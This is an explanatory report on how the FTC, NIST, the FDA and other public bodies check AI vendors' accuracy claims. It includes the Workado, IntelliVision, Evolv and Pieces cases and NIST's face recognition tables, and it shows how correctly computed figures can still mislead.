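# Government re-testing of AI vendors' performance claims

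## What is a government re-test, and how can a true figure mislead?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish figures on how well those systems work, such as how often a face recognition program picks out the right person, how many tumours a scan reader finds, what a chatbot scores on an exam, or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. These vendor-reported figures appear in advertisements, technical papers and applications to regulators. Public bodies in the United States and Britain check some of them. A government re-test is a new measurement of the system, made by a public body or by someone it pays. If officials only read the vendor's documents and judge whether they support the claim, the check is a review.

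A correctly calculated figure can still mislead customers. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that figure came from tests on academic writing, and the best result on other kinds of text was 74.5%. Workado's customers were mainly advertisers, marketers and students.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

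Accuracy is the share of all items that a system gets right, and it combines two different abilities. Sensitivity, which software engineers often call recall, is the share of true cases that the system catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag.

Suppose a detector of AI-written essays has a constant sensitivity of 60% and a constant specificity of 95%, and three schools each run 1,000 essays through it.

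| AI-written essays among the 1,000 | AI-written essays caught | Human essays left alone | Human essays wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 475 | 25 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 60 | 855 | 45 | 91.5% |
| 20 | 12 | 931 | 49 | 94.3% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its accuracy equals sensitivity × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of true cases, so as true cases become rarer, accuracy approaches the specificity and the poor sensitivity has little effect. A vendor could truthfully quote the last school's 94.3%, even though honest students wrote 49 of the 61 essays flagged there. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate at that school, at 98%. The CAUL OER Collective's *Diagnostic test 'accuracy'*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives a medical example in which 10 people in 100 have a disease, so a test that never detects it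 is right 90% of the time.

For this reason the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of diagnostic tests to report sensitivity and specificity together. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) has a worked example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have the condition. The test is positive for 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and negative for 168 of the 169 others, a specificity of 99.4%. Overall accuracy is 96.4%, but a reader given only that figure couldn't tell that the test missed seven of the 51 people with the condition. The guidance also says a test has no diagnostic value if it comes up positive equally often in people with and without the condition, however high that rate is.

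Most detectors produce a score, and someone sets a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Lowering the essay detector's threshold makes it catch more AI-written essays but also accuse more honest students.

A face recognition system that judges whether two images show the same person can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is how often it says that two different people are the same person, and the false non-match rate is how often it fails to recognise two images of one person. (In the terms of the essay detector, these are 100% minus the specificity and 100% minus the sensitivity, respectively.) Raising the threshold pushes the false match rate towards zero and the false non-match rate towards one, according to the annexes to *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.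 Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who runs its face recognition tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that nobody can state the accuracy of such an algorithm as a single percentage. Testers instead fix the false match rate at, say, one in a million and report the false non-match rate at that setting.

Which error matters more depends on how face recognition is used. In a 2019 NIST announcement, Grother gave the example of a phone that fails to recognise its owner, who can simply try again. When police search a database of faces, a false match can put an innocent person on a list of candidates for investigation.

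### How a correctly computed figure misleads

AI systems learn from examples and tend to do best on similar material, so a test that resembles the training data can overstate how well they perform elsewhere. Workado's figure had this fault. In the most extreme case, called contamination, the training data includes the test questions themselves. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US and UK, warns that systems with prior exposure to a test's contents, or even its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material. Evaluators can address this by using held-out data, which is test material the vendor has never had. A test can also mislead by leaving out hard cases. The FDA describes studies that include very healthy and severely ill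 people but omit those in between, who are harder to diagnose. Such a study can report accurate figures for a device that will perform worse in a clinic.

A vendor can also truthfully quote a high sensitivity measured at a threshold that produces many false alarms. An essay detector that flags every essay, for example, has a sensitivity of 100%. A sensitivity figure is close to worthless without the specificity *at the same threshold*. So is a comparison between two products when each is measured at the threshold its maker preferred.

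Averages can hide differences between groups, especially when errors are rare. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that many face recognition algorithms are 98–99% accurate for every demographic group, by a measure that counts failures to recognise the right person. Yet the false positive rate in the worst-served group is often more than 100 times that in the best-served. Both statements can be true because the rates are so small. If one group suffers a false match once in 100,000 comparisons and another once in 1,000, the gap is about a tenth of a percentage point, too small to notice in an overall figure. But at a border gate that makes thousands of comparisons a day, the higher rate can produce false matches daily for people in the second group.

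Something similar happens with language models, the systems behind chatbots. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work published in February 2026, gives examples in which a set of models had the same average score, roughly 83%, on two reasoning tasks. One task was about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. When asked the same question again, the models switched between right and wrong answers more often on the logic task than on the tables. That difference would matter to a buyer who needs the same answer every time, but the averages don't show it.

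The vendor also chooses which test results to publish. For language models, these mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer with dozens of benchmarks to pick from can leave out the ones it lost. NIST's statisticians distinguish two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of questions like them. Buyers usually want to know the generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. When NIST compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor's claim that its model beat a rival's on a benchmark can therefore be true but of little use to a customer.

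Finally, the system tested may not be the system on sale. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the US Department of Homeland Security's test facility in Maryland, advised officials in that state to confirm that the version tested matches the version they are buying, because developers update face recognition algorithms frequently. Even if the versions match, the algorithm is only one part of the product. The outcome also depends on the camera, the software that decides whether a picture is good enough, the check that a live person is present, and the human who resolves doubtful cases. With a language model, results depend on the prompt and settings. The international network's guide notes that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

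### Four levels of checking

An agency can check a vendor's figure at four levels, roughly in order of effort.

A government agency can read the vendor's evidence. This is cheap, but the reviewer sees only what the company hands over. If the company discloses enough, the review can expose problems such as a missing specificity figure, an unsuitable set of test cases, or unreported results for a subgroup. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies for the full table of right and wrong results, results by site and demographic group, and how many people the company planned to test, actually tested, and left out of the analysis.

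A government re-test can reproduce the vendor's test, running it again to see whether the same number comes out. Reproduction catches mistakes, lucky runs and undisclosed settings. It cannot catch bad test data, since the data are the same. It also depends on the vendor having described the procedure precisely. NIST conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for making AI evaluations reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

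Testing the product on new data is a stronger check, because the vendor cannot have tuned the product to data the vendor has never seen. In July, NIST (2026) launched a general programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations contribute datasets that nobody else can access, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores under each model's name. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, so it has produced little evidence so far.

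The most demanding check is a trial of the system in use, either staged or live. Arun Vemury of the Department of Homeland Security defines the usual terms in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities* (2022). Technology testing examines one component, typically on a large existing collection of images, and belongs with the tests on data just described. Scenario testing has new volunteers use a complete system for a realistic task under controlled conditions. Operational testing measures a particular installation with its actual users, which is more realistic but gives testers less control. They often do not know who walked past the camera, so Vemury notes that some questions about performance across racial groups or skin tones need a scenario test.

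NIST has tried to run several kinds of check on the same product. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) starts with model testing "to confirm claimed capabilities", followed by red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and then field testing, in which people use it normally. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, for tasks such as meal planning. The pilot was a small trial of a method, so it provides little evidence about how vendors' figures generally hold up when re-tested.

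The level of a check is separate from who did the measuring. An agency may run a test itself, commission one, rely on one that others carried out for their own purposes, or only review the vendor's own evidence. The FTC relied on an outside test with Workado, where both accuracy figures came from results that the underlying model's developers had posted online. News reports tend to describe all four approaches as the government "finding" something, though these approaches deserve different amounts of trust.

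### The public bodies and their powers

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency acts against a claim after a company has made it and does not approve AI products beforehand.

NIST is a measurement laboratory inside the Department of Commerce. It tests what developers choose to submit, and it cannot ban a product or fine anyone. Its AI centre published its work as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre's tasks included supporting the secure deployment of American AI and tracking competition with China, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The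 centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The FDA is a licensing authority, so a company generally needs its clearance or approval to sell a medical device in the United States, and submits its own studies when it applies. The Department of Homeland Security is a buyer of identity-check systems, which it uses at airports and borders. Its Science and Technology Directorate tests these systems and advises the rest of the department on what to buy.

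The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute and a counterpart to NIST, has tested face recognition for police forces. The AI Security Institute, a safety institute within the British government, examines the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their protections. It depends on developers' cooperation for much of its access.

These roles shape what each body measures, and few of them exist to check vendors' claims. NIST compares algorithms, some of them prototypes, with one another and says that it does not test the finished commercial products built around them. Homeland Security withheld the names of the companies in its large trial of remote identity checks, so outsiders cannot compare a company's score with its advertised performance. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* lists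 this anonymity among the obstacles to interpreting the results.

Many government tests measure a product for which the vendor never published a comparable figure. A fair comparison needs the same metric, the same threshold, a similar population and the same version of the system, and vendors seldom publish all of that. Held-out data make comparison harder still, because a vendor cannot have published a score on test material it has never seen. Even a careful re-test therefore usually ends with someone judging whether two different tests were similar enough to compare.

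## What evidence has the FTC used against inflated AI accuracy claims?

In its main cases about AI accuracy, the FTC has relied on other people's measurements, reports of products failing in use, and gaps in the companies' own files. It can do this because the law requires sellers to have adequate evidence for a claim when they make it. If a seller lacks that evidence, the FTC can win without measuring the product.

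### The substantiation rule

The FTC (1984) set out the rule in a policy statement on advertising. An objective claim, such as an accuracy rate, implies that the advertiser has a "reasonable basis" for it. Customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was no such basis, so the FTC treats the lack of one as a violation of Section 5 in itself. A company that advertises with the words "tests prove" must have the tests. For claims that mention no particular kind of support, the FTC decides how much is enough by weighing the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

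A company that advertises a claim before testing it has broken the rule, even if the tests later support the claim. However, the FTC will often decline to bring a case if the later evidence proves the claim true, and may settle for a narrower order if the evidence only suggests that it is. The FTC can also charge that a claim is false, in which case the date of the evidence doesn't matter. In the Workado case, it pleaded both alternatives, alleging that the accuracy claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated".

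Investigators usually start with a private letter asking for the company's evidence and issue a formal demand if necessary. A substantiation case is therefore mostly a review of documents. It can show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, but that doesn't establish how well the product works. The three FTC cases below ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

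### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, put its detector online in November 2022 and later sold unlimited use for $49 a month. The FTC traced the detector's underlying model, which Workado had not built, to a public repository. Students in Norway had posted it there as part of an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries, and that it could also detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The company did not test whether the model worked on such material.

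The students, Sivesind and Winje, had already published results that cast doubt on Workado's accuracy claim. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* reported that this detector was 98.2% accurate on academic text, close to Workado's advertised 98.3%. On non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and, according to the FTC's complaint, this detector caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

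When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, its press release described that last number, a sensitivity of 53.2%, as an "accuracy rate" of 53% on general-purpose content and attributed it to "independent testing". Chris Mufarrige, director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, added that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The testers were independent of Workado but had built the model they were testing. The complaint describes no test by the FTC itself.

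Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of the missing specificity. If both numbers come from one test set that was half human and half AI-written, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

74.5% = (53.2% + specificity) ÷ 2

The specificity, or share of human text the model classified correctly, is then 95.8%. This is an estimate, because the FTC did not state in the complaint that the two numbers came from the same test set or that the set was evenly split. The same calculation on the students' academic results gives a specificity of 96.7%.

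| | Academic text | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| Sensitivity (AI-written text caught) | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Specificity (human text left alone), calculated | 96.7% | 95.8% |

On these figures, the detector classified human writing almost as accurately outside academia as inside it. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from AI-written text that it labeled as human. A coin toss would have been far worse, because it would also have flagged half of the human text as AI-written.

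The FTC's complaint made a narrower comparison that is accurate. It described a marketer who pastes in AI-written copy to learn whether a detector would catch it. Only sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that the tool flags, matters to that customer, and 53.2% is barely better than a coin toss. An editor checking a freelancer's work would have learned more from the tool. If half the articles were AI-written, about 93% of those it flagged would have been AI-written, though only about two-thirds of those it cleared would have been human-written.

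A client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), mistakenly repeated the 53% figure as an accuracy rate. Even with that error corrected, Workado's advertised accuracy was about 24 points above the best accuracy anyone had measured on the kind of text its customers submitted.

The settlement included no payment. Workado did not admit wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*. The company may not make claims about how well its detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence and file four annual compliance reports, and it had to send customers a letter, drafted by the FTC, saying that it had stopped making the claims. Each violation could cost up to $53,088. The order requires evidence that is timely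 as well as sound, and CyberScoop took this to mean that Workado would have to keep re-testing as new language models appear.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its algorithms to independent testing before advertising them again, arguing that ordinary customers cannot test accuracy claims themselves. The terms the FTC announced when it made the order final in August 2025 include no such requirement, so Workado can still produce its own evidence.

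### IntelliVision and NIST's public results

The FTC's case against IntelliVision drew partly on a government re-test run by another agency, NIST. IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software is used in home security systems, told trade customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and advertised "zero gender or racial bias". It had also submitted algorithms to NIST, which publishes its face recognition results under the developers' names.

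The FTC used NIST's test results in its 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of 19 December 2023, ranked by false non-match rate. Their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth.

The NIST rankings are strong evidence against IntelliVision's claim to be near the top of the market, because that claim was about rank. They reveal less about the product, since a rank doesn't show how far an algorithm trails the leaders. The FTC also didn't identify any error rate advertised by IntelliVision that NIST's results could have confirmed or refuted.

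The FTC relied on the company's own records for the remaining claims. IntelliVision had advertised that it trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The company also promised that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged only that IntelliVision's tests were too weak to support such an unqualified promise and had not compared demographic groups. The complaint does not report that the FTC tried to fool the system itself.

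The bias claim was harder to assess because people disagree about what makes a system unbiased. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman the following year, voted for the charge but declined to define bias. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that an unbiased system could be one with equal error rates across groups, but that others might look at the developers' intentions or at how carefully they trained the system. Because IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises "98% accurate" without saying what material the figure applies to.

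The commissioners approved the final order 5–0. The FTC allows IntelliVision to claim accuracy or a lack of bias only if the company relies on competent and reliable *testing*, which is more specific than the "evidence" the FTC required of Workado.

### Evolv's scanners

The FTC drew on failures in schools in its case against Evolv Technologies. Evolv sells a walk-through scanner, Express, which uses electromagnetic fields and AI software to detect weapons. When the FTC sued in November 2024, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. Evolv had advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

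In October 2022, Express reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the press release reports a "50% false alarm rate" after the change, which could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of all scans set off a false alarm. Another *Concurring Statement*, by Ferguson (2024), summarises the wider allegation that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that settings that caught more of them pushed the false positive rate as high as 50%. The advertisements had promised both fewer missed weapons and fewer false alarms, but schools had to choose between them.

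A single missed knife disproves a promise to detect every weapon. But nobody can estimate from such incidents what share of weapons the scanners catch, because incidents come to light only when something goes wrong, and knives that pass through unnoticed are never counted. There were also anecdotes in Evolv's favor. The company pointed to weapons found in schools in Illinois and Kentucky, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. Data from the school district in Rockford, Illinois, showed five knives detected, along with repeated alarms over items such as laptops.

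#### The two versions of the stadium report

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, part of the University of Southern Mississippi, ran a staged test of Evolv's Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, which produced a detection rate. The next year Evolv released a 25-page report of the results and announced "excellent scores". In a company post, Evolv gave a composite score of 2.84 across 41 functional areas and said Express had, on average, met the test's criteria.

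A 52-page version included worse results: Express had detected only 58% of the knives and had missed two micro-compact handguns on two attempts, NBC Chicago reported. The longer report became public because IPVM, a security research firm, received it by mistake in reply to a public records request. The composite score combined 41 areas, so customers could not see the result for knives from it.

On its web form *NCS4 Full Report Request*, Evolv said the full report contained sensitive security information and offered it, under a confidentiality agreement, to security professionals responsible for deploying the scanner. This reason for keeping the details private has some merit, since a list of weapons that get through would help an attacker.

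The FTC's other complaint about the test concerned its independence. Evolv had described the centre as "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences, all without telling customers. Evolv had partly disclosed its role in the design, since its announcement said it had developed the criteria in cooperation with the centre. But if the allegation about the removed findings is right, the public report was closer to a vendor's own evidence than to an outside test.

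Evolv also claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology, but the BBC found that this was untrue, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*.

#### New York's subway trial

New York City's police department tried the scanners in the subway from July to October 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms, and about one in eleven was for a weapon. EFF objected that each false alarm leads officers to expect an armed person, which puts someone unarmed in danger.

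About 4.3% of the subway scans were false alarms, far below the 50% reported from the school. The two figures aren't directly comparable because students carry laptops and binders, and the school had raised its scanner's sensitivity. The subway totals also leave out any weapons the scanners missed, so they can't be used to calculate the share of weapons the scanners detected. The scanners found no guns, which could mean that they missed some or that nobody carried one through.

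The final totals came too late to prompt the settlement, which Evolv's executives signed on 23 September 2024, while the trial was still running.

#### The order and Evolv's reply

A federal magistrate judge approved the settlement that December, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs and test results. It defines such evidence as tests or other expert work that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

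Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. Many of the excluded schools would have had a chance to judge the scanners for themselves.

The commissioners disagreed over whether the FTC could let schools cancel their Evolv contracts. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the part of the FTC Act used against Evolv permits only orders about ongoing or future conduct, so the agency can't use it to recover money for past violations. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from the cancellation terms because she considered them a form of refund. Ferguson thought the terms were lawful because schools would get nothing back for past payments, but he placed them "on the very edge" of the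 FTC's authority.

Evolv told NBC Chicago that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy of Evolv's products" and had objected only to old marketing materials. This is partly right, because the order restricts what Evolv may say and sets no minimum detection rate for its Express scanner. But the FTC also criticized the product itself, alleging that the scanner missed weapons at ordinary settings.

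### Pieces Technologies and a rate of one in 100,000

Texas took a similar approach to a language model in September 2024, under its own consumer protection law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised low rates of hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements by the model. It claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. Texas called the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

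To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* independently checked outputs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but a summary counts as evidence only if somebody has compared it with the patient's record.

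How the metrics are defined matters just as much. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) noted that Pieces had devised the metrics itself. Someone had to decide which errors were severe and whether to count them per summary or per statement. If every summary contained 50 statements and errors were rare, the error rate per statement would be about 50 times lower than the rate per summary.

The settlement addressed this problem of definition by requiring Pieces either to disclose clearly what its advertised metrics mean or to have a third-party auditor substantiate them. The agreement runs for five years, but Texas can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Pieces did not have to concede that its figure was wrong. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and said that the state had misrepresented the agreement. It stood by its hallucination rate, and the true rate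 remains in dispute.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The FTC has brought cases over AI claims under both Democratic and Republican leadership. In September 2024, under its Democratic chair Lina Khan, the agency announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It brought the Workado case the following year, when all its commissioners were Republicans.

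In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service named "Active Listening". The dispute was over whether the firms offered the service they advertised, so the FTC did not need to measure an error rate.

The FTC has also proposed a policy that uses "accuracy" in a different sense. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, under the proposal companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and urged the FTC to return to protecting consumers.

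The students who tested Workado's model knew which passages ChatGPT had written, so they could count the model's mistakes. But many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer. To show that a company had made a model less accurate on such questions, the FTC would first have to decide which answer was accurate.

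## What does NIST find when it tests face recognition software?

NIST has compared developers' face recognition software for more than 20 years, using photographs labelled by person so that the software's answers can be scored as right or wrong. It runs the tests itself on held-out data, which makes them re-tests, but few developers publish their own error rates for NIST to check.

### How the test works

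To enter NIST's age estimation track, which is free and open to developers worldwide, a developer signs a participation agreement and runs its software on a NIST validation package to make sure the software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's. The developer then encrypts the software and sends it to NIST. Developers can submit to each of the main tracks once every four months. They send what NIST calls "compiled black-box libraries", which NIST can run without learning how they work.

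NIST runs the software on photographs that the developer never sees. For a large 2019 study, NIST used pictures from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The software converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers describing the face, and gives each pair of templates a similarity score. Every developer uses its own scale. In Grother's slide presentation *Face Recognition* (2026), Idemia's algorithm scored one pair of photographs of John Lennon at 6,803.72 and Paravision's scored the same pair at 0.4118, both strong matches.

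Because algorithms use different scoring scales, NIST sets a separate threshold for each one, at the score that gives a chosen false match rate, such as 1 in 100,000. It then publishes the false non-match rate, or miss rate, at that threshold under the developer's name. Since NIST chooses the false match rate, a vendor can't improve its miss rate by accepting more false matches.

NIST updates the tables as new algorithms arrive. They have no pass mark, and Grother's slides describe the tests as neither certification nor procurement.

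### Mugshots, border photographs and kiosks

The same algorithm can produce very different miss rates on different photographs. Neurotechnology, one of the participating companies, gives NIST's results as of 19 October 2026 on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. The table then listed 451 developers, with one algorithm each.

| Photographs compared | False match rate set by NIST | Neurotechnology's miss rate | Best rival's miss rate | Median miss rate |
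|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border with kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The first and last rows use the same false match rate, so their miss rates are comparable. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed about 17 times as many true matches with kiosk photographs as with mugshots, and the median miss rate was 30 times higher. Police take mugshots in controlled conditions, with the person facing the camera. Kiosks take pictures without an operator. Many faces tilt downwards, some are partly outside the frame, and other people appear in the background.

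Developers' results on mugshots differ little. A vendor with the median result could advertise 99.56% accuracy, and few buyers would care that the best rival reached 99.80%. On border photographs, the median miss rate was about 17 times the best rival's. An algorithm can therefore do very well on posed photographs and fall far behind on harder ones. Neurotechnology's algorithm was close to the best rival's in most rows, but it missed four times as many matches as the best rival's when heads were turned.

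The leading algorithms tend to do well on all types of photograph, so their ranks vary less between tests. In March 2026 a new algorithm from the American company ROC ranked fourth on mugshots, in the top ten on kiosk photographs and 14th on photographs of turned heads, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Even a leading algorithm can rank near the top on kiosk photographs and have a miss rate above 3% on them.

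Accuracy also falls as photographs age. In Grother's slides, a recent algorithm searched 1.6 million faces for people who had been photographed ten years earlier, in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. For adults, the Bipartisan Policy Center counted 45 of 105 search algorithms that were more than 99% accurate on mugshots in April 2023. Only three stayed above 99% when the database grew to 3 million and the photographs were taken at least 12 years apart.

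### Which results vendors quote

Most of the accuracy figures that face recognition vendors advertise from these tests are NIST's own numbers, so they almost necessarily match NIST's results. But vendors choose which results to advertise. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in most of the one-to-many tests, in which software searches a database for a face. ROC (2025) called itself the "#1 Western vendor" in one such test, which could be true even if an Asian company ranked higher. Innovatrics highlighted its results on webcam and visa photographs.

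A vendor can also choose which of its improvements to report. According to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, one company reported that its new version made 66.6% fewer errors than the old one when searching for faces in profile, but only 6.9% fewer when comparing border and kiosk photographs. The company disclosed both figures, but a buyer of airport kiosks who saw only the first would expect far too much of the upgrade.

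Several vendors' claims to lead NIST's tests of age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a photograph, can all be true because they refer to different measures or dates. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reported that in August 2025 Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 and Idemia had the lowest false positive rate in one category. The same month, Cognitec (2025) claimed first place by averaging its ranks across both sexes and six regions. The following March, ROC (2026) claimed first place for ages 13 to 16 with a newer algorithm.

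An algorithm with a low average error can still put many people in the wrong age band. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in 2024 Yoti's algorithm had an average error of 1.88 years for ages 13 to 16, the lowest in the table. That is a large improvement on 2014, when the best algorithm NIST tested had an average error of 4.3 years, though on a different set of people. But Yoti's algorithm placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the right age band (its true positive rate). It also wrongly placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in that band, the error that matters most to a website that must keep younger children out.

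The six vendors in the first round, in 2024, also differed widely. That round included a "Challenge 25" test of whether software can stop underage customers from buying restricted goods. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports false positive rates on one set of photographs ranging from 4.7% for Incode to 35.3% for Neurotechnology. Yoti advertises an average error of 2.0 years for ages 6 to 17 on visa photographs, but that is also NIST's result, not a separate company figure that NIST confirmed.

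Apple publishes a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, which unlocks its phones, and warns that the rate is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13. The figure appears in Grother's slides without a NIST measurement beside it, so it remains a vendor's claim. Among vendors' advertising claims, IntelliVision's claim to be among the most accurate on the market still conflicts most clearly with NIST's tables.

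NIST's recognition tables don't show how well a product detects presentation attacks, which are attempts to fool a face check with a photo, video or mask. An algorithm that correctly matches a printed photo to the person pictured may still let in someone else holding the print. NIST tests attack detection in a separate track, and a vendor's high rank for recognition is no evidence that its product would pass that test.

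### False matches across demographic groups

In December 2019, NIST published its main study of how errors differ between demographic groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Each algorithm's threshold was the same for everybody, as in nearly all real systems. Most academic studies had instead compared groups' miss rates at equal false match rates, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false matches.

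When the same threshold was used for every group, miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In photographs of people applying for immigration benefits, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans, though several Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among children and elderly people than middle-aged adults.

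Misses and false matches have different causes. Misses depend heavily on image quality, so poor photography can make them more common in some groups than in others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of lighting that underexposes dark skin and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall travellers. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras would do little to reduce the difference. One possible reason for it is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

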